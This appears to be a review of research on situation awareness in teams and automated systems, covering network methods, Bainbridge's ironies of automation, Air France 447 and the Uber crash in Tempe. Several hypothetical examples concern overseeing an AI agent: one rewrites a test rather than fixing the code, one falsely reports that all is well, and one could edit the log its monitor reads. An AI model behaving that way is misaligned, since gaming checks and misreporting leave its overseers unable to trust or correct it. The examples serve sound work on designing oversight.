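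Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2021) then did their own meta-analysis, *The validity of situation awareness for performance*, using a systematic search that found 678 results in 77 papers. The mean correlation was 0.26, so differences in measured awareness account for about 7% of the differences in performance. Individual results could plausibly fall between −0.15 and 0.60. They conclude that improving people's awareness may not improve their performance much. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pools 87 studies, describes the association as moderate and positive.

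The lower figures are more trustworthy because they include the unfavourable results. Low figures do not mean that awareness is unimportant. In simulated air combat, researchers found that F/A-18 pilots did better when their flight's awareness was more accurate, but each further gain in accuracy helped less. A correlation understates this kind of relationship because it assumes a straight line. Awareness may also matter mostly in the rare minutes when something goes wrong, which an average over a smooth run would barely reflect. But the figures are too low for a good awareness score to be proof that a system is safe.

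### Scoring two people together

Comparing two people's answers requires two scores, one for accuracy and one for overlap. Suppose that in an exercise, two officers are coordinating the rescue of a fishing crew, and a researcher stops them to ask five questions.

| Question | Correct answer | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people are missing? | Four | Four | Four |
| How badly hurt are they? | Severely | Slightly | Slightly |
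| How dangerous is the area? | High threat | Low threat | Low threat |
| Who is in charge of the rescue? | Navy | Army | Army |
| What else does the rescue need? | A helicopter | A helicopter | A ship |

Officer A answers two of the five questions correctly (40%), and officer B answers one (20%). They give the same answer to four questions, so their overlap is 80%, and a researcher who measured only agreement would rate the pair highly. But only one of those shared answers, the number missing, is correct. The officers would probably find each other easy to work with, and neither would have much reason to question the plan.

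Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, refuse to count a shared mistake as shared awareness. They studied 17 people, most of them military personnel, who were training to rescue missing or captured colleagues, and stopped the exercise 15 times to ask seven questions. Most of the questions had to be answered for every incident the person knew of, so an answer could be partly right. For each question they compared two people's proportions correct, p₁ and p₂:

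similarity = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| ÷ (p₁ + p₂)

If one person is right about three incidents out of four and the other about one, the similarity is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5. If either person has nothing right, the similarity is zero. The formula's weakness is that it compares scores rather than answers. Two people who are each right about two incidents out of four get a perfect 1, even if they are right about different ones. Two people who are each right about only one incident also get a 1. To measure what a pair has in common, a researcher should also count the correct answers they share, as in the table.

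Saner and colleagues also corrected for incidents that people had imagined. If three incidents had happened and a trainee reported four, the count was off by a third, so the researchers multiplied the trainee's score on the other questions by 0.67. A trainee who got 90% of those questions right would end up with 60%. They argue that without such a correction, people who believe things that aren't true score too high.

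Shared awareness was better among people further from the central joint team, perhaps because the joint team had to follow every incident while the others could concentrate on their own. The researchers had expected pairs with close ties to the joint team to share the most awareness, since that team was meant to collect and pass on everyone's information.

### When nobody has the answer key

In the rescue exercise, the staff who marked the answers had also fed the incidents into the exercise, so they were likely to know the correct answers. Markers seldom have this advantage in real work. In an experiment at a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, researchers asked process experts to answer the same questions as the operators, to provide the answer key. Although the questions seemed direct, the experts agreed only moderately, and the level of agreement differed between pairs of experts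 who had seen more or less of the experiment. An operator's score could therefore depend on which expert had written the key.

With an AI agent the problem goes deeper. Suppose one is repairing a program that sometimes charges customers twice. It has spent an hour on the payment code, then abandoned that and rewritten one of the tests that check the program. A researcher could pause it, which is often safer than pausing an aircraft, blank the operator's screen and ask one question for each level:

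1. Perception: which files has the AI agent changed since you last looked?
2. Comprehension: why did it stop working on the payment code and rewrite the test?
3. Projection: what will it do next if the new test fails?

The researcher can check the answer to the first question against the record of file changes. To grade the answer to the third, the researcher can let the AI agent continue, preferably several times from the same point because it may act differently each time. If the agent asks for help in 14 of 20 runs and rewrites the test again in the other 6, a good operator should have expected it to ask for help but allowed for the possibility that it would rewrite the test.

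The second question may have no known answer. Endsley notes in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that even the developers of a machine-learning system often do not know which features of a situation it uses. The first condition for an adequate picture may then fail, because no member of the system holds the fact in a form that anyone can check. This is a harder case than the nuclear one, where the experts disagreed about a plant that people had designed part by part.

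The reason an AI agent gives when asked can be a misleading answer key, though a convenient one. If the reason is false, operators get full marks for believing it and none for rightly doubting it. Two operators who have read the same false explanation will also agree perfectly, like the officers who both thought the area was safe.

Researchers can partly work out by experiment why an AI agent changed course and rewrote a test. They could return the agent to the moment before the change, remove one thing it had seen, such as an error message, and run it again many times. If it now rewrites the test far less often, the message helped to cause the decision. This method takes time and tests only the causes that somebody has thought of.

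For routine use, it is more practical to ask comprehension questions with checkable answers, such as whether the new test still detects a double charge. The answer to that question also bears directly on whether the operator should step in. Where researchers do ask for the AI agent's reasons, the marking scheme needs to accept "I can't tell from what I have seen" as correct, because sometimes it will be the only correct answer.

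## Measuring awareness across a whole system

Testing operators one at a time can show that someone didn't receive a piece of information, but not where in the system it was lost. Researchers who work with the distributed theory therefore try to map the knowledge held across a whole system during a job, and to mark which members use each part of it at each stage. Making such a map takes several steps, all of which require analysts to use their judgement.

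### From an interview to a map

Analysts start by recording what people say during the work or interviewing them afterwards. The usual interview is the Critical Decision Method, which Klein described in 1989. It grew out of a 1954 technique for asking people in aviation about accidents and near misses. The interviewer asks an expert to recall an unusual incident, and they pick out the points where the expert had to make a decision. The interviewer then asks a fixed set of questions about each point: what the expert was trying to achieve, which signs prompted the decision, what information was available, which piece of it mattered most, and whether any of it seemed doubtful.

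Next, the analysts reduce the answers to concepts. In their study of the Royal Navy frigate, Stanton and colleagues interviewed an expert who said that the "process is scripted but the situation determines the plan", and mentioned the nature of the threat, the intelligence available and the climatic conditions. The analysts reduced this answer to the concepts "threat", "intelligence" and "weather".

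They then join the concepts in a propositional network. A proposition is the smallest statement that can be true or false, such as "the ship has weapons". "Ship" and "weapons" become two points in the network, joined by a line labelled "has". Other labels might be "knows", "causes" or "is". Without the labels, the network would show that two concepts are related but not how.

Finally, the analysts mark which concepts are in use in each phase of the work and, if they can, who is using them. Stanton and colleagues suggest marking them with colours. Two members who need the same concept in the same phase will probably have to communicate about it, so the marked map shows where to look for a transaction.

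In *The Situation Awareness Weighted Network (SAWN) Model*, Ali, Kalloniatis and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this procedure. People can mean different things by the same word, and it is hard to know when a map is complete. A software developer might say "finished" to mean that a program works, while a colleague means only that it has passed its tests, yet both would add the same concept to the map. Ali and colleagues dealt with these problems by defining their terms, trying them out on staff, and deciding beforehand which parts of an organisation to include, although an analyst who does this will not find gaps in the parts left out.

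### The frigate's operations room

The frigate was a Type 23, a class the navy first used mainly to hunt submarines and later also to fight aircraft and other ships. The simulator was at a naval school called HMS Dryad. Observers followed the Anti-Air Warfare Officer during an air attack and the Principal Warfare Officer during attacks by ships and submarines. An observer sat behind the officer and plugged into the officer's console to hear the radio traffic. The observers recorded speech, gestures and handwritten notes.

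The crew sat side by side but talked mostly through headsets while watching their own screens. Each of the two warfare officers had access to 20 outside radio circuits. When something was unclear, people sometimes pointed at a screen, which a recording of the radio alone would not have captured.

Of the 64 concepts on the finished map, 12 had links to at least five others. Stanton and colleagues treated these as the core of the knowledge the system needed. The 12 included the enemy's intent, the range, the targets and the chance of a hit. The analysts then counted how many were in use in each phase.

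| Phase | Core concepts in use (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Planning resources and strategy | 7 |
| Identifying and classifying targets | 5 |
| Assessing the threat and allocating targets | 8 |
| Engaging targets | 10 |
| Reassessing and reallocating weapons | 8 |
| Controlling outside ships and aircraft | 9 |
| Positioning the ship | 10 |

Planning comes before the mission, but different parts of the crew carry out the other six phases at the same time. The number of concepts in one phase therefore understates how much the whole crew has to keep track of. Stanton and colleagues suspected that workload and uncertainty rise with the number of concepts in use, but left this for later research to test.

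The map describes the knowledge the job requires. The analysts built it from an expert's answers and an analysis of the tasks, had experts check it, and described it as an "ideal" collection of knowledge. It shows that a crew engaging a target should be using the enemy's intent, but not whether the officer directing the missiles that day knew what the enemy intended. A crew that had lost track of the enemy would get the same map. To find out what the crew knew, analysts would have to draw another map from what the crew actually said and compare the two.

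### Adding the tasks and the members

Stanton and colleagues used a method called Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), which has three networks. The task network shows the goals and how they depend on one another. Analysts take it from a hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a large goal into smaller ones and adds a plan for when to pursue each. The social network shows who communicates with whom, and it can include machines. The information network is the propositional network, which represents knowledge.

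The frigate's task network includes a loop. The crew identifies a target, ranks it against the others, assigns a weapon and fires. A hit frees the weapon for another target, while after a miss the crew may assign a weapon to the same target again. The study found that most information passed through the two warfare officers, but it did not include a diagram of the social network.

The networks are more useful together. Suppose the missile director needs to know a target's status before firing. The task network shows when the director needs it, the information network shows that "status" belongs to that task, and the social network shows whether the director has a link to anyone who holds it. If there is no link, the analyst has found a gap before anyone makes a mistake. Analysts can also delete a link and work out what would go wrong.

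Ali and colleagues tried to measure how much understanding passes along each link in a social network, which a diagram of the links alone does not show. They studied an Australian military headquarters, using a survey of 24 questions about the documents and people that staff relied on, and weighted each link by Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. In their illustration, one person tells a second something that only draws attention to an event. The second compares it with a document and gives a third person a better understanding. The third then consults another document and gives a fourth the highest level of awareness. However, the weights come from the staff's own reports, so they share some of the weaknesses of self-ratings.

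### Density and sociometric status

Analysts often summarise a network with a few numbers. Density is the proportion of possible links that exist. In a network of n members where links have a direction, each member could have a link to each of the n − 1 others, so:

density = number of links ÷ (n × (n − 1))

Sociometric status measures how busy one member is compared with the size of the network:

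status = (links in + links out) ÷ (n − 1)

Suppose an operator asks an AI agent to repair a program that sometimes charges customers twice. The system has five members: the operator, the AI agent, a test suite that checks whether the program behaves correctly, a log of the AI agent's actions, and a monitor that reads the log and alerts the operator to anything suspicious. The operator and the AI agent send each other messages, which makes two links. The AI agent runs the test suite and receives the results, which makes two more. The other three links run from the AI agent to the log, from the log to the monitor, and from the monitor to the operator.

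Five members could have 5 × 4 = 20 links, so the density is 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35. The AI agent has two links in and three out, which gives it a status of 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. Now suppose the link from the monitor to the operator fails, perhaps because the alerts go to an old email address.

| Member | Links in | Links out | Status | Status after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
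| AI agent | 2 | 3 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Test suite | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Log | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Monitor | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Density falls only from 0.35 to 0.30, even though the operator has lost the one source of information that does not come straight from the AI agent. If the AI agent wrongly reports that all is well, the operator can no longer learn of the error from any other part of the system.

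If the AI agent's messages to the operator failed instead, density would also fall to 0.30, but facts about the agent's work could still reach the operator through the log and the monitor. Density is the same for both failures, so an analyst also needs to trace how each fact the operator might need would reach them. The analyst should check whether there is a path from where the fact first appears, and whether that path avoids the member whose work the operator is checking.

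Even the route through the monitor starts with an action by the AI agent. If the AI agent could edit the log, the monitor might read a false record. Sending the test results directly to the operator would add a route that bypasses the AI agent's reports and raise the density to 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40. This would help only if the tests were sound.

Analysts can also count messages instead of links, but this can hide the important ones. Suppose that in an hour the operator sends the AI agent one instruction and gets three progress reports back. The agent runs the tests 50 times, gets 50 results and writes 200 log entries. The monitor reads all 200 entries and sends the operator one alert. The AI agent's status is now (1 + 3 + 50 + 50 + 200) ÷ 4 = 76, while the operator's is 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. Losing the alert, one message out of 505, would barely change any figure for the whole network, though it may be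 the only message that would have made the operator step in.

### Networks compared with questions

Linda Sorensen's doctoral thesis, *Distributed Situation Awareness: Experimental Studies into Team Work* (2012), contains the most thorough tests of these methods. One of its experiments compared the network method with the two best-known tests of individual awareness, SAGAT, in which people answer factual questions, and SART, in which they rate their own awareness.

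Sorensen divided 34 students into two teams of 17 and gave both the same puzzle. They had to work out from scattered reports who would carry out an attack, what the target was, and where and when it would happen. One team was a hierarchy, with a coordinator, four team leaders and three members under each leader. In the other team, anyone could exchange information with anyone else.

The two teams did not differ significantly on the individual measures, with median SAGAT scores of 12 and 13 out of 21 and median SART scores of 4 and 5. But their networks did differ. Sorensen used written answers to the Critical Decision Method's questions to map 15 concepts and 26 links for the hierarchy, and 18 concepts and 28 links for the fully connected team. Members of the hierarchy also sent information directly to each other 326 times and fetched it from shared web pages 167 times, compared with 119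 and 747 times in the fully connected team. Sorensen concluded that networks are the more sensitive measure of a team's awareness.

The comparison was not quite fair to SAGAT. Sorensen asked its questions at the end, although the standard method is to interrupt the task. The individual scores also had to pass a test of statistical significance, but the networks did not. Two transcripts will almost always produce somewhat different networks, and with only one network per team, there was no way to judge how much they would differ by chance. It is also not clear that the teams' awareness differed, since both solved the puzzle, in about 38 and 41 minutes. The networks may reflect a difference in how the teams worked rather than in their awareness.

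The published densities, 0.53 for the hierarchy and 0.41 for the fully connected team, are also puzzling. Even if direction is ignored, 15 concepts could have 105 links, so 26 links would give a density of about 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.18 for the fully connected team. The hierarchy still has the denser map, but the published figures are not a safe basis for comparison with other studies.

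Sorensen also left out any concept that came up fewer than four times in the hierarchy's answers, or fewer than five in the other team's, so that the map would show what the group had in common. This makes sense for describing a team but is risky when looking for a missed warning. If one person out of 17 had noticed the decisive fact and mentioned it once, the map would not contain it.

### Whether analysts agree, and whether the maps are accurate

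A map is not much use if another analyst would draw a very different one. To test how well analysts agree, Sorensen had 25 students in five teams play a strategy game on a chessboard, communicating only by typed messages. A program called Leximancer, the main analyst and two other people each picked out the important words from the transcripts. The program agreed with each person on 87% to 90% of the words. When the three people sorted the resulting concepts into relevant and irrelevant, each pair agreed on at least 80%.

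To test accuracy, Sorensen used a task analysis to predict which concepts a team should have for each version of the game. "Reveal", for example, should come up only when some of the pieces are in disguise. The score was a hit rate:

hit rate = predicted concepts found ÷ all predicted concepts

If the analysis predicted 14 concepts and a team's messages contained 9 of them, the hit rate would be 9 ÷ 14 = 0.64. Sorensen compared the messages with the Critical Decision Method, which the players completed as an online questionnaire after each game. The messages had a higher average hit rate than the questionnaires, at 0.70 versus 0.54 in the text of the thesis and about 0.65 versus 0.51 when averaged from the scores in its tables. The tables also give every team the same questionnaire score in two different games, which may be a copying error.

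This probably reflects how people remember. After a game, players describe what seems important in hindsight, while their messages record what they were attending to at the time. In a separate review of methods, Sorensen adds that people may not want to expose a colleague's mistake in an interview. If researchers can use only one method, she recommends analysing communications, partly because this shows how awareness develops during the work. It also doesn't interrupt anyone, although someone has to transcribe any speech.

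The hit rate does not penalize wrong or useless concepts, so a team that mentioned everything would get a perfect score. The test also compares what teams said with what an analyst thought they should say, so it cannot detect an important concept that the analyst failed to predict.

Sorensen notes that the Critical Decision Method, which relies on interviews, cannot assess the technological members of a system, since machines cannot be interviewed. With a radar, for example, the method can only record what people say about it.

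### Sixty teams and a board game

Sorensen's largest experiment tested whether teams with better distributed awareness also perform better. In it, 300 students in 60 teams of five played a version of the same game. Each player controlled one blue piece, and the team tried to capture as many red pieces as possible without capturing yellow, green or blue ones. Blue pieces had to outnumber a red one to capture it, so the players had to cooperate. In some games the opposing pieces moved, and in some they all looked yellow until a blue piece came close.

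Sorensen tested 12 teams in each of five structures, which differed in who could message whom. For each structure, the thesis reports the proportion of red pieces captured, the rate of attacks on the wrong pieces, and the density of the map of concepts in the teams' messages.

| Structure | Who could message whom | Red pieces captured | Attacks on wrong pieces | Density of concept map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
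| Chain | Neighbours in a line | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Y | Neighbours in a line with a fork at one end | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Circle | Neighbours in a ring | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Wheel | Everyone through one central player | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Fully connected | Everyone with everyone | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The Y teams did best on both measures. Fully connected teams captured no more red pieces than the chains, and attacked wrong pieces far more often. By the thesis's count, the Y teams captured 3 wrong pieces, the fully connected teams 52 and the wheels 74. Those counts imply error rates of about 0.18 and 0.26 for the last two structures, so the table, if anything, understates their errors. Opening every channel did not help these teams, which is consistent with the theory that extra messages can get in the way. But the game was short and had simple rules, and Sorensen expects the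 best structure to depend on the task.

Sorensen measured distributed awareness as the share of concepts in the messages that were relevant to the game. This share correlated at 0.923 with the rate of capturing red pieces and at −0.520 with the rate of attacks on the wrong pieces. *Y is best* (Sorensen and Stanton, 2013) presents the positive correlation as evidence of a link between distributed awareness and performance that earlier research had seldom shown.

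A correlation of 0.923 is very high for this field, where Bakdash and colleagues found an average of 0.26 between measured awareness and performance. This may be partly because Sorensen added up the scores of teams with the same structure. Such totals usually correlate more strongly than the scores of individual teams, because differences between the teams cancel out. The thesis does not state how many data points went into the correlations.

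The measure may also partly reflect the result it is meant to predict. Sorensen used a list to decide which words were relevant, and it included "red", "take" and "win", but also "okay" and "hurry". A team that is capturing red pieces has more reason to write about them, so success may lead to relevant talk as well as result from it. The list was also open to dispute, since two of the people who applied it in this experiment agreed on only 75% of the concepts, below Sorensen's standard of 80%.

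A more serious problem is that relevant words can express a false belief. A player on one team asked whether they could take yellow pieces, and thought so. A teammate replied that it would at least save going around them. The first player then pointed out that the rules did not allow it, and the teammate apologised. The exchange, which took seven messages and just over a minute, shows one member correcting another, but "take" and "yellow" would have counted as relevant even if nobody had checked the rules.

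The wheel teams show the same problem on a larger scale. Their concept map was the second densest, and its most central concept was "take", yet they took more wrong pieces than any other group. Neither density nor centrality measures whether the players understood which pieces they were allowed to take.

### What the better teams wrote

To see what good teams do differently, Sorensen selected 12 of the 60 teams, six that had captured many red pieces and six that had captured few. She sorted their messages into situation reports, requests, orders and everything else.

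| Type of message | Six better teams | Six weaker teams |
|---|---|---|
| Situation reports | 2,444 | 1,140 |
| Requests | 952 | 958 |
| Orders | 785 | 442 |
| Everything else | 114 | 389 |

The better and weaker teams asked for information almost equally often. The main difference was that the better teams volunteered more of it, sending more than twice as many situation reports. Their members also shared the communication more evenly, whereas one player tended to dominate in the weaker teams. *Keeping it together* (Sorensen and Stanton, 2016) argues that situation reports help members make sense of a situation as it develops and do their separate jobs.

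This seems a plausible account of how meta-awareness develops. People learn whom to ask partly by hearing what others know, so a team that volunteers very little may not know where to send its requests. But the experiment cannot establish the cause, because Sorensen chose the teams by their results. A team that is doing well also has more to report. If many of the better teams had the Y structure, the structure might explain both their messages and their success.

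### Using the method with an AI agent

All of these teams were made up of students who played games or solved puzzles for about an hour. A retired colonel confirmed that the board game resembled those used to train commanders, but the players had no specialist knowledge to combine and no experience of working together. None of the teams included an AI system. The measure's weakest assumption is that talk is a sign of awareness, and adding an AI system would make that assumption less reliable.

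An AI agent writes a great deal, mostly on the subject. Adding its messages to a transcript would probably raise the share of relevant concepts, so the system would seem more aware by this measure even if the operator read none of them. Researchers could reduce the problem by giving each member its own map and counting a concept for the operator only when the operator had used it, for instance in a question or a decision. However, this would underestimate the awareness of an operator who read everything and wrote nothing.

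The networks are more dependable for tracing particular facts. Before the work starts, researchers can list the few facts that would make the operator step in, such as the AI agent rewriting a test instead of repairing the program. Afterwards, they can look for each fact in the log, the monitor's alerts and the messages, and ask the operator about it directly, as SAGAT does. If the operator doesn't know that the AI agent rewrote the test, researchers may find the change in the log but not in the monitor's alerts. The designers should then repair the monitor, since more training for the operator would not have helped.

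## How automation has left operators without the picture

An operator is out of the loop when they have been watching automation do a job and no longer know enough to step in. The problem is much older than AI agents and has appeared in factories, cockpits and self-driving test cars. Investigations of two fatal accidents show in detail what information existed, which people or machines had it, and where it stopped being passed on.

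### From doing a job to watching it

Suppose an operator keeps the level in a tank steady by opening and closing a valve. They have to look at the gauge to do this, and they learn from every adjustment how the tank responds. Once an automatic controller moves the valve, the operator only has to watch. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why watching is harder to do well than it looks.

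Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write the readings in a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

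The controller also removes clues that something is wrong. If the tank develops a slow leak, the controller opens the inlet valve a little wider to hold the level steady, so the gauge shows nothing wrong until the valve is fully open. Then the level drops quickly. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can camouflage a failure, and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Meanwhile the operator gets out of practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction.

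When the automation can no longer control the process, the operator has to take over. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A sudden handover leaves no time for this. The operator has to act with the least information just when the process is behaving unusually and the job demands more skill than normal.

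### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers often automate a job because they think people are unreliable. Bainbridge's first irony is that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. Her second is that designers leave operators with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks may have little to do with one another, and the designers may have given little thought to helping operators do them.

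Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in installing a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asking the operator to check them. The computer works faster and takes more factors into account, so nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and if the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, that judgement is a weak check. In one study she cites, a system performed worse with a computer aid because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer.

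*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a rereading of Bainbridge, repeats her argument that a plant should not hire unskilled people to monitor it, because they would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over. This leads to her last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that was too risky, having them practise on a simulator. She thought the machine should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she considered a reliable automatic response essential. If such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

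### Testing the idea

*Ironies of Automation* is mostly argument. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of that argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions. The experiment compared five degrees of help: people worked alone, received recommendations, approved the program's choices before it acted, could veto those choices, or had no part in the decisions. The expert system then failed, and they had to decide for themselves.

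People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and how much awareness they lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept. Automation mainly reduced comprehension, so people could still report basic facts about the situation but understood less of what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working with information to passively receiving it. If so, a better display may not be enough, because people also need to work with the information it shows. The task was much simpler than flying an aircraft, so the experiment is better evidence for this mechanism than for how much awareness people would lose in other settings.

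Endsley later summarised some thirty years of such research as the automation conundrum, which she restates in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*. The conundrum is that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. By "more" she means automation that covers more functions, runs for longer, has more authority or handles longer sequences of tasks.

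Despite the conundrum, better automation can still reduce accidents. Suppose an old controller fails 100 times a year and its operators catch 90 of the failures. A new controller fails only 4 times a year, but its operators have stopped paying close attention and catch 2. They now miss half of all failures instead of a tenth, but uncorrected failures fall from 10 a year to 2. The danger is that the plant's managers still count on operators to catch nine failures out of ten, and so leave out other protection.

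### Air France 447

The BEA, France's air accident investigator, published its final report on flight 447 in 2012. The captain had gone to rest at about two in the morning, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ten minutes later, the airspeed tubes iced up and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after that, killing all 228 people on board.

The first failed transaction was between the aircraft and the crew. The disconnection set off a loud alarm, but the false speeds that had caused it triggered nothing nearly as noticeable. The aircraft's computers also switched the controls to a mode called alternate law, which lacks the normal protection against stalling. The monitoring that triggered this switch was designed to react to events such as ice in several tubes at once, so the computers had something close to a diagnosis. The pilots received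 only a series of messages about lost functions, but no explanation that the speed readings were unreliable. One message gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which could suggest that the main risk was flying too fast.

About ten seconds after the disconnection, both pilots said they had lost the speed readings. They had identified the central fact, but they did not connect it with the other symptoms or with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had practised for such an event in a simulator a few months earlier, but that exercise had not produced as many messages.

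Information also failed to pass between the pilots. Each had a small control stick at his side, where the other could not easily see how he was moving it. The pilot flying pulled the nose up without explaining why, while his colleague was reading messages and did not at first realise that they were climbing. When the monitoring pilot noticed and asked for a descent, the pilot flying agreed, but his stick inputs kept the aircraft climbing. The monitoring pilot then tried to help by switching his colleague's display to another source of speed data. The original source was about to recover, so the change prolonged the false reading.

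The stall warning sounded in the cockpit continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. Another alarm had been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning began, and the BEA thinks the pilots may not have identified the stall warning in the noise, or may not have believed it. As the stall got worse, the computers began to reject the speed readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot flying later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

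The captain came back 97 seconds after the disconnection. The co-pilots could tell him only that they had lost control, did not understand why and had tried everything. He had not seen the climb, and the aircraft was now falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. He had less than three minutes to work out what was happening, whereas Bainbridge's operators took at least a quarter of an hour to get a feel for a process that was working normally.

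Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2016), in *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure*, object to explaining the accident as the crew's loss of awareness. They divided it into three phases, drew a network of the relevant knowledge for each, and listed what was missing, such as the monitoring pilot's knowledge of his colleague's stick movements. They attribute the loss of awareness to the whole system, as supporters of the distributed theory usually do, and want investigators to ask which transactions were inadequate or never happened.

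That question is useful because it leads to the missing message and the hidden sticks as well as to pilot training. But the networks are not independent evidence for the answer, because Salmon and colleagues built them from the BEA's analysis and a transcript of the cockpit recording. They mainly reorganise what the BEA had found. A separate analyst agreed with 91% of the concepts in the networks but only 75% of the missing ones, probably because listing what was missing means judging what people ought to have known. The networks also don't explain why the pilot flying kept pulling back. The BEA considered several reasons, including stress, confusion about the aircraft's speed and a display that was directing him to raise the nose, but could not settle on one.

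### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The job of the operator in the driver's seat was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out what the car's sensors and software recorded.

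| Seconds before impact | What the software recorded | What the operator was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately an unknown object and a vehicle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path; an emergency | Looking down, about to look up |
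| 0.2 | Still an emergency; the software sounds an alert | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The operator takes control | Steering left |

The software detected the woman early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object although she was walking steadily across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

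When the software finally detected an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second. Uber had designed this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies during that second, but the software didn't signal to her that the delay had begun. An immediate signal would probably not have saved the woman, because the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop even under full braking. A useful warning would have had to come earlier, while the software was still changing its classification of what it had detected. The operator's tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but not this uncertainty. A warning for every uncertain object might have produced so many false alarms that operators ignored them.

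The operator could have seen the woman without the software's help. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and begin to respond. But the operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means paying too little attention to a machine because it seldom fails. Complacency helps explain how such a habit develops, but watching a show while responsible for a moving car is also a choice.

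Uber knew other things that it could have used to prevent the collision. It trained operators to expect pedestrians crossing in the middle of a block, and operators routinely encountered them, but it did not design the software to account for them. The company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's before the crash. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the staff in each car from two people to one. A second person might have seen the woman or reminded the operator to watch the road.

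The company had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking, because their radar could interfere with the company's own. In Volvo's simulations, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but tests with a dummy and a real car also suggested that the system would have helped.

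The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. A distributed account would begin with the company. Salmon and Plant use automated vehicles to argue that researchers need to consider the awareness of technologies and whole organisations. In Tempe, a study of the driver's seat alone would miss that the car relied on the operator to make up for its limitations, and that the company had evidence that operators were not always watching but did not respond by adding protection to the car.

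Uber later repaired several of these links. The software kept an object's history when its classification changed, the Volvo systems stayed on, and a second person returned to the car. A new camera system alerted the operator and notified a supervisor when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds.

### Whether more automation always costs awareness

Accidents are a biased sample because cases where the operator took over in time rarely get long reports. The psychologist Christopher Wickens named the general claim the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The claim is that more automation improves results in normal operation but makes them worse when the automation fails.

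Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested the claim in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but operators had less situation awareness and performed worse after a failure. These declines were most likely when machines selected actions as well as analysing information.

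An earlier experiment, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), only partly fits this pattern. People recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the actions for them, but they had higher awareness and lower workload when it selected among the options. Automating a decision may free people to monitor the wider situation, at least in some tasks.

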